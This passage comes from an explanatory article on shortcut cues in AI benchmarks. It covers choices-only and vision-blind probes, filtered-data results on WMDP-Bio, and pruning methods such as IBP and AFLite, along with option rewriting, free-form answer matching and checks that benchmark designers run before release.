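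Some evidence also suggests that shortcuts have had little effect on which models rank highest. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) tested models on sets of questions designed so that a model using only the answer options could do no better than chance. No model fell markedly in the ranking. In the more recent *BenchMarker* audit, removing the questions flagged for shortcuts left the order of ten models unchanged, even though the top two were only 0.4 points apart.

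If developers had been selecting for models that exploit answer options, some of those models would probably rank lower in these comparisons. But the ranking would stay the same if selection had helped every model about equally. Neither result compares the versions of a model that a developer kept with those it discarded, which would test the effect of selection more directly.

### Cues that need no training

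A model can use some cues the first time it sees them. In one science question, the options for what best demonstrates a heat-releasing reaction are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only these options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

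*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question text. When shown only the answer options, all twelve scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% this way on ARC, a set of school science questions where guessing gets about 25%. Letting models reason before answering raised the options-only score in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and raised the score with the question included in 25. Longer reasoning helped only slightly more.

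They also read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC. In some, the model relied on superficial cues, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model tried to guess the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered incorrectly, its guess matched 9% and 13% of the time.

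So part of a model's choices-only score can come from the knowledge the benchmark is meant to test. The written explanations passed several consistency checks, but they may not show how a model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues also can't rule out that some models had seen the questions in training, which would make the missing question easier to guess.

*BenchMarker* uses this distinction to count shortcuts. Three models see only the answer options for each question, choose one, and guess what the question was. The audit flags a shortcut only if they choose the right option but guess a different question. On TruthfulQA, this reduces the share of suspicious questions from 83% to 6%.

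The 6% figure probably underestimates how many questions contain usable cues. A model could work out a TruthfulQA question from its answer options and still choose the option that begins with "no". The automated judge also disagreed with human annotators on 18% of the questions they checked across the benchmarks. The 83% figure, however, includes successes that came from knowledge. Excluding those successes makes sense for a test of factual knowledge, but not for a test of vision.

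### What a model without the knowledge can score

Results on WMDP-Bio better show how much cues alone can contribute, because O'Brien and colleagues trained models without most of the relevant knowledge. They first showed three ordinary models only the answer options, and the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. The highest score came from Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly end before the test's release, so a leak is unlikely to explain it.

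All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%. If their successes had been independent, this would have happened on about 14%. They were evidently using the same cues or background knowledge. At least one cue requires no knowledge of biology, since always choosing the longest option scores 46%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reported 42% for the same rule and found that options such as "All of the above" are correct most of the time.

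O'Brien and colleagues then compared a model trained on unfiltered text with two models whose training data excluded documents about dangerous biology. These models saw both the question and the options. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Training data | 405 questions all three models guessed | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weaker filter | 56.8 | 33.9 |
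| Stronger filter | 49.1 | 34.7 |

The filtered models scored about twice as high as guessing would on the 405 questions. General biology that the filter left in probably helped a little, but a designer who saw only these scores could easily conclude that the models knew far more about the subject than they did.

Even on the other 868 questions, the filtered models scored about nine points above chance, or six standard errors. The screening removed a question only if all three models guessed it, so weaker cues could remain. O'Brien and colleagues also ran a version of the test that scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models fell to chance on it. This suggests that much of their remaining advantage came from comparing options, although that version also used a somewhat different set of questions.

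### Which patterns each route can carry

Training data that resembles a test can teach a model only the biases that the two share. A model can also benefit from obvious cues that are absent from the benchmark's training split. For example, it may have learned elsewhere that the longest option is often right. But this works only if the model can predict which answer a cue favors, and it has no basis for predicting that "left" is the usual answer to one test's questions about pianos.

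A model can benefit from an accidental pattern like that only through leaked answers, selection by test score or knowledge of the test. That knowledge can come from an audit as well as from the designers. For example, anyone who has read that books are usually the closer object in CV-Bench can use that fact, whether or not it is true of other photographs.

VQA-CP and VSI-Super are good evidence that methods can benefit from peculiarities of a test without training on its answers. In both cases, the regularities run through the whole test, and developers knew about them or had built them into their methods. None of the studies discussed here shows a model picking up a small accidental pattern through a leak or selection. For such patterns, the objection is still strong, and a within-test probe's score is better evidence of how someone could exploit a test than of how much existing scores are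 inflated.

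## Removing shortcuts without creating new ones

The simplest way to fix a shortcut found before a benchmark's release is to delete the questions that a blind probe answers best. But this changes how common each answer is among the remaining questions, which can create a new shortcut.

Suppose "lamp" is an option in 100 two-option questions and the right answer in 70 of them. A blind probe learns to choose "lamp", so those 70 questions get high bias scores and the other 30 get low ones. If the designer deletes the 60 questions with the highest scores, "lamp" is right in only 10 of the remaining 40. A new probe can then score 75% by always avoiding "lamp", compared with the 70% the first probe could score by always choosing it.

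### Pruning in small batches

Iterative Bias Pruning (IBP), which Brown and colleagues propose, reduces this risk by deleting a few questions at a time and scoring the rest again:

1. Cross-validate a blind probe on the remaining questions to give each one a bias score.
2. Stop if no score is above a threshold τ.
3. Delete the b questions with the highest scores, or fewer if that would exceed the total budget B.
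4. Stop if B questions are gone. Otherwise return to step 1.

With b = 20, removing the first two batches in the lamp example leaves 30 questions where "lamp" is right and 30 where it is wrong. The next probe has no basis for favoring either answer, so IBP moves on to other questions. The original scores would still have marked for deletion the 30 questions where "lamp" is right.

Smaller batches overshoot less but require more rounds. One round with the language-model probe takes about 36 minutes on VSI-Bench with one H200 processor. Deleting 2,768 questions in batches of 200 would take 14 rounds, or up to about eight hours. The random forest trains in seconds, and Brown and colleagues used its scores for IBP on VSI-Bench.

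IBP adapts AFLite, a method that *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced to build a large test of commonsense reasoning. A typical question of this kind says that a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too large, and asks what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer. Crowd workers wrote the questions in such pairs, called twins.

Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, on 6,000 of the questions and discarded those. They used the model to convert each of the other 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text. In each round, they trained 64 simple linear classifiers on these embeddings, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions, and had each classifier predict the answers to the rest. A question's score is

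score(x) = correct predictions for x / all predictions for x

At first, each question gets about 50 predictions. AFLite then deletes the 500 highest-scoring questions, provided they all score at least 0.75, and repeats the process. It stops when fewer than 500 questions score that high or fewer than 10,000 remain. This left 12,282 questions in WinoGrande.

One deleted question described a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found "them" exciting. A model can answer this by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loved. Many questions shared this structure, although no single word gave the answer away.

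AFLite's classifiers receive the whole question, so AFLite may also remove questions that a model answers by understanding them. IBP has less of this problem on a vision benchmark, because its probe doesn't receive the image and so can't use it to answer correctly.

Filtering also left about a third of WinoGrande's remaining questions without their twins, so the words those twins shared are no longer guaranteed to appear equally often with each answer. Sakaguchi and colleagues released about 31,000 of the deleted questions as extra training data. A separate-data probe trained on the larger set that includes them would learn patterns that AFLite had removed from the test, and could miss any that the filtering created.

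### Random removal as a control

A smaller test gives noisier scores, so a change after pruning could be due to chance. To check this, Brown and colleagues also delete the same number of questions at random. Random removal leaves scores unchanged on average, and repeating it shows how much they vary by chance.

The control also matters when a designer runs a within-test probe on the pruned set. With five folds, a probe on all of VSI-Bench trains on 4,104 questions, but a probe on the 2,362 questions left after pruning trains on about 1,890. The second probe's score could fall because it has less training data, even if the shortcuts are still there. Comparing it with a probe on a random subset of 2,362 questions removes this difference in training size.

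Sakaguchi and colleagues also removed questions at random. They measured how much the distribution of embeddings differed between the two possible answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after random removal and 0.12 after AFLite, so the smaller size of the dataset doesn't explain the drop. But AFLite had selected questions using the same embeddings, so the result can't show whether a different model would still find patterns.

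### VSI-Bench-Debiased

To make VSI-Bench-Debiased, the smaller version of VSI-Bench discussed earlier, Brown and colleagues wrote a separate filter for each question type instead of using IBP. They removed 2,768 questions with these filters, which used answer statistics such as how close an object's size was to the average for its category.

The table gives scores in percent for LLaVA-Video-7B after fine-tuning on VSI-Train-10k. The vision-blind gap is the score with the video minus the score without it. The last column is calculated from the other two.

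| | Full benchmark | Questions kept | Questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With video | 57.1 | 48.7 | 64.3 |
| Without video | 44.7 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| Vision-blind gap | 12.4 | 16.7 | 8.7 |

The video helped about twice as much on the questions the filters kept as on those they removed. Ten random removals left an average gap of 12.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the gap of 16.7 left by the filters is very unlikely to be due to chance. The fine-tuned model had learned its shortcuts from other rooms, so it is a more independent check than the statistics behind the filters.

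However, the gap widened partly because the blind model lost more points on the pruned version, which left more for the video to recover. On the full benchmark, the blind model lost 55.3 points, and adding the video recovered 12.4 of them, or 22%. On the pruned version, it lost 68.0 points, and the video recovered 16.7, or 25%. Random removal doesn't control for this effect because it barely changes the blind score. Models can earn fewer points without the video on the pruned test, but the evidence that pruning makes the video more useful is weaker than the wider gap suggests.

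The results for other models fit this explanation. The gap widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, which had the highest blind score of the seven models tested, and by 4.3 for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video. For the other five, the change ranged from −0.5 to +2.2 points.

Brown and colleagues then ran IBP itself, both separately within each question type and in a simpler form that used one ranking for all multiple-choice questions and another for all numerical questions.

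| Method | Questions removed | Gap | Gap after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, ranked by answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| IBP by type, equal share of each | 54.0% | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| IBP by type, same counts as the filters | 54.0% | 14.5 and 14.7 | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

When IBP ranked by format, the average bias score of the remaining questions fell steadily, but the gap barely changed. A falling average is weak evidence that pruning works, because deleting the highest-scoring questions automatically lowers the average. After 2,500 deletions, the average for multiple-choice questions was 0.200, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. By then, pruning may have begun to reverse some of the cues.

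The filters also changed what the benchmark tests. Easy direction questions rose from 4% of the total to 9%, and medium ones fell from 7% to 2%. The filters did about two points better than IBP. The last two rows of the table have the same mix of question types, so this difference must come from which questions each method removed within a type. Because the filters changed the mix from the original benchmark, Brown and colleagues advise against treating the pruned version as a replacement.

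They didn't run TsT on the pruned set, so nobody knows how much a probe could still learn from it. Some shortcuts are hard to prune away. The filters removed 63% of all object-size questions. Suppose a filter removed the same share of bed questions, starting with the beds closest to the average length. If bed lengths follow a normal distribution, always answering 216 cm would still score about 82%, down from 92%, because even unusual beds are close enough to the average for that answer to earn most of the credit.

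For comparison, Brown and colleagues also pruned MMMU, where their probe had gained little from training. They ranked its 847 multiple-choice questions by how much training had raised each one's bias score, then deleted the top 100. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5. In 1,000 trials of random removal it ranged from 4.6 to 8.8, so the rise could easily be chance. A small change would be expected if MMMU had little to prune, but the same model's gap also hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased, where the filters did have an effect. MMMU is therefore a weak control, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge.

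### GoldenSwag and the limits of a prompted check

A filter can pass the test its designers had in mind but fail a stronger one. HellaSwag's designers generated the wrong endings for this sentence-completion test by machine and replaced those that a classifier could easily reject. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), a critique of commonsense tests, treats a model's ability to infer the right ending without the text as a threat to a benchmark's validity, for example when only that ending is grammatical.

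Chandak and colleagues report that Chizhov and others (2025) found models could reach 70% on HellaSwag when prompted with the endings alone. Chizhov's group then selected a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag, on which this prompting worked less well. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a choices-only probe, it scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

As with their other benchmarks, they don't state whether they trained this probe on a separate training split or on half of the test set. If they used HellaSwag's own training split, the probe's score suggests that the selection kept questions with the usual cues and dropped confusing ones. If they used half of GoldenSwag, the probe may also have learned patterns that the selection created.

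In either case, GoldenSwag resembles MMStar, where an untrained model also missed cues that a trained one could learn. Training the same probe on equal numbers of questions from GoldenSwag and from random subsets of HellaSwag could show whether the selection made the problem worse.

### Why a blind score can be too low

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on 7,706 multiple-choice questions about medical images from six datasets. The models averaged 62.63% accuracy with the full input, 53.96% without the image and 29.71% with only the options. The researchers then filtered and repaired questions from three of the datasets to build a set of 1,000, also called MedQA-MM, keeping 22.6% of the candidates.

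On the new set, accuracy was 5.21% without the image and 12.33% with only the options. Random guessing would score 20% on questions from two of the sources and about 26% on those from the third. The filter removed questions that models could answer without the image, but scores this far below chance reveal another pattern, in which the answer that looks most plausible without the image is now usually wrong, as on parts of OVO-S-Bench.

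A model could exploit this by ruling out that answer and guessing among the others. If there are K options and the blind choice is right with probability a, this succeeds with probability

(1 − a) / (K − 1)

The next table uses a = 5.21%.

| Options | Ordinary guess | Guess after ruling out the blind choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 47.4% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 23.7% |

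The advantage is small with five options, though the pattern would nearly reveal the answer with two. Still, 23.7% is uncomfortably close to the 26.59% that models scored on MedQA-MM with the image and full text.

The calculation is an inference that Wang and colleagues don't make. It assumes that a blind model always chooses an option. Some of the wrong answers may have been refusals, which don't rule out any option. The calculation may also understate the problem, because a trained probe might learn that the second most plausible option is often right.

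The pattern arises because a blind model gets some questions right by luck. If it guesses on 1,000 five-option questions that contain no shortcut, it will be right on about 200. A filter that deletes those 200 leaves a set on which all of the model's guesses are wrong. Deleting only the questions that three different models all get right would be safer, since three independent guessers would all be right on only about eight of the 1,000.

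A designer can also bring the blind score up to chance by restoring some of the removed questions. A set with 948 five-option questions that the blind model gets wrong needs about 237 that it gets right, but MedQA-MM has about 52.

A filter that keeps mostly the questions models get wrong may also favor questions with errors. If the answer key is wrong, a knowledgeable blind model will appear to fail, and the question will look free of shortcuts. Medical experts reviewed 70 of the models' errors on MedQA-MM and attributed 29 mainly to problems with the question or its data. Reviewing a sample of the discarded questions would show whether such problems are more common among those the filter kept.

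The models also scored slightly higher with only the image and options, at 28.47%, than when they saw the rest of the text too. This would be expected if the filter favored questions whose text points to a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues used a language model to look for cases where the text had overridden decisive evidence in the image. They found that this had contributed to 32 of 300 errors, so it can't be the whole explanation.

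### Rewriting the options

Rewriting keeps questions that pruning would discard. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to make small edits that removed one cue at a time while keeping the correct answer and the medical point of the question. They then ran 17 model configurations 20 times on the original and edited versions.

| Cue removed | Pairs of questions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The right option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 points |
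| Only the right option has a certain kind of location or range wording | 101 | −4.77 points |
| Wrong options use words such as "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.50 points |

Accuracy might have fallen because the edits made the questions harder in some other way. To check this for length, Wang and colleagues compared which options models chose before and after the edit. Models chose the lengthened distractors 9.47 points more often and the unedited distractors 2.87 points less often. In a separate test with only the options visible, shortening the right answer made models choose it 6.79 points less often. These results are good evidence that models use length, although a longer distractor may also sound more plausible. The effect varied widely between models, with GPT-5.4 losing 1.8 points of accuracy on the length edits and the small Qwen3.5-2B losing 10.7.

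Medical experts reviewed 150 of the edited questions and had no concerns about the validity of 142. But many cues are difficult to edit safely. Of 65 questions where text inside the image strongly hinted at the answer, only 15 could be repaired without spoiling the image or redesigning the question.

Rewriting can also create the opposite shortcut. In every question edited for length, at least one distractor is now longer than the right answer, so a probe trained only on edited questions could learn to avoid the longest option. The cue disappears only if the right option is the longest about as often as expected by chance.

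In MedThinkVQA, one of the six datasets, the right option is the single longest in 277 of 720 questions, or 38.5%, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues found safe edits for 139 of the 277. Using those edits would lower the share to 19.2%, close to chance. Editing all 277 would lower it to zero and reverse the cue, because the single longest option would then always be wrong.

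### Rebalancing the images

Designers can also add or replace images so that the same question has different answers. VQA v2, a revision of the VQA dataset, pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. A text-only model gets the same input for both images and must give the same answer, so it can be right on at most one. This holds however strong the model is, as long as the test includes both halves of every pair.

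Partial credit weakens this protection. If a benchmark asks the same question about a 180 cm bed and a 240 cm bed, a blind answer of 210 cm scores 0.7 on the first and 0.8 on the second under VSI-Bench's rule. To limit the best single guess to about half the credit, the two sizes would have to differ by a factor of about two. Ceiling lights vary that much, but beds don't. For objects that vary little in size, Brown and colleagues suggest removing the questions or looking for more varied examples.

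### Free-form answers

If the cues are in the answer options, a benchmark designer can stop showing the options. In answer matching, as Chandak and colleagues call it, a model sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model then checks whether that answer matches a reference answer. Even a small model can do this check well because it doesn't have to solve the question itself.

To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues measured their agreement with a trusted grader using Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

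π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of responses on which the graders agree, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often they mark answers right. If two graders each accept 70% of answers and agree on 90% of them, P_e is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and π is 0.76.

On hard questions from the MATH dataset, where a program can check the answers, matching with a model of 1.7 billion parameters had a π of 0.97, while a far larger model that judged answers without a reference had 0.72. Multiple-choice marking had 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option on questions they couldn't answer without the options. On two tests with answers written in words, recent models matched answers about as reliably as human graders.

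In Chandak and colleagues' tests, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options. The main drawback is that many multiple-choice questions can't be used, because they make sense only with their options or have several acceptable answers. Human reviewers found 493 of 800 MMLU-Pro questions suitable, even though a language model had already screened out more than half of the original 12,000. The remaining questions leaned more toward science and mathematics. They didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once.

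Removing the answer options doesn't remove cues in the question. VSI-Bench's numerical questions have no options, but training raised the blind probe's score on them by 21.9 points, compared with 13.6 on the multiple-choice questions. The two formats are scored differently, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but a model can clearly still guess free-form answers such as the length of a bed.

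### Checks before release

Before changing anything, a designer can run a strong model zero-shot without the image, and again with only the options. The designer can then run a within-test probe with grouped folds, using shuffled answers as a baseline. If there is a training split, the designer can add a separate-data probe trained on the same number of questions.

The next step is to read the questions with the highest bias scores. The probe doesn't show whether a cue is accidental or part of what the benchmark should measure, so someone has to decide whether to rewrite, rebalance, delete or accept each group of questions. The designer should also keep every deleted question and record why it was removed, because later checks depend on both.

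After changing the benchmark, the designer should repeat all the blind tests. At least one probe should differ from the one used to select questions for removal, since a filter aimed at one model may leave cues that another can use. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the language model flagged 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal and the random forest flagged 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists. The designer should compare each result with results on random subsets of the same size. They should also check each type of question separately for scores well below chance as well as above it, because opposite cues can cancel out in the total.

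People should also answer a sample of the remaining questions with the image, to confirm that the answer key is right and the questions can still be answered. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing scores for the full input, the options alone, the text without the image, and the image with the options. They also recommend recording which questions contain suspected cues, which have been edited, and whether an expert has checked the edits.
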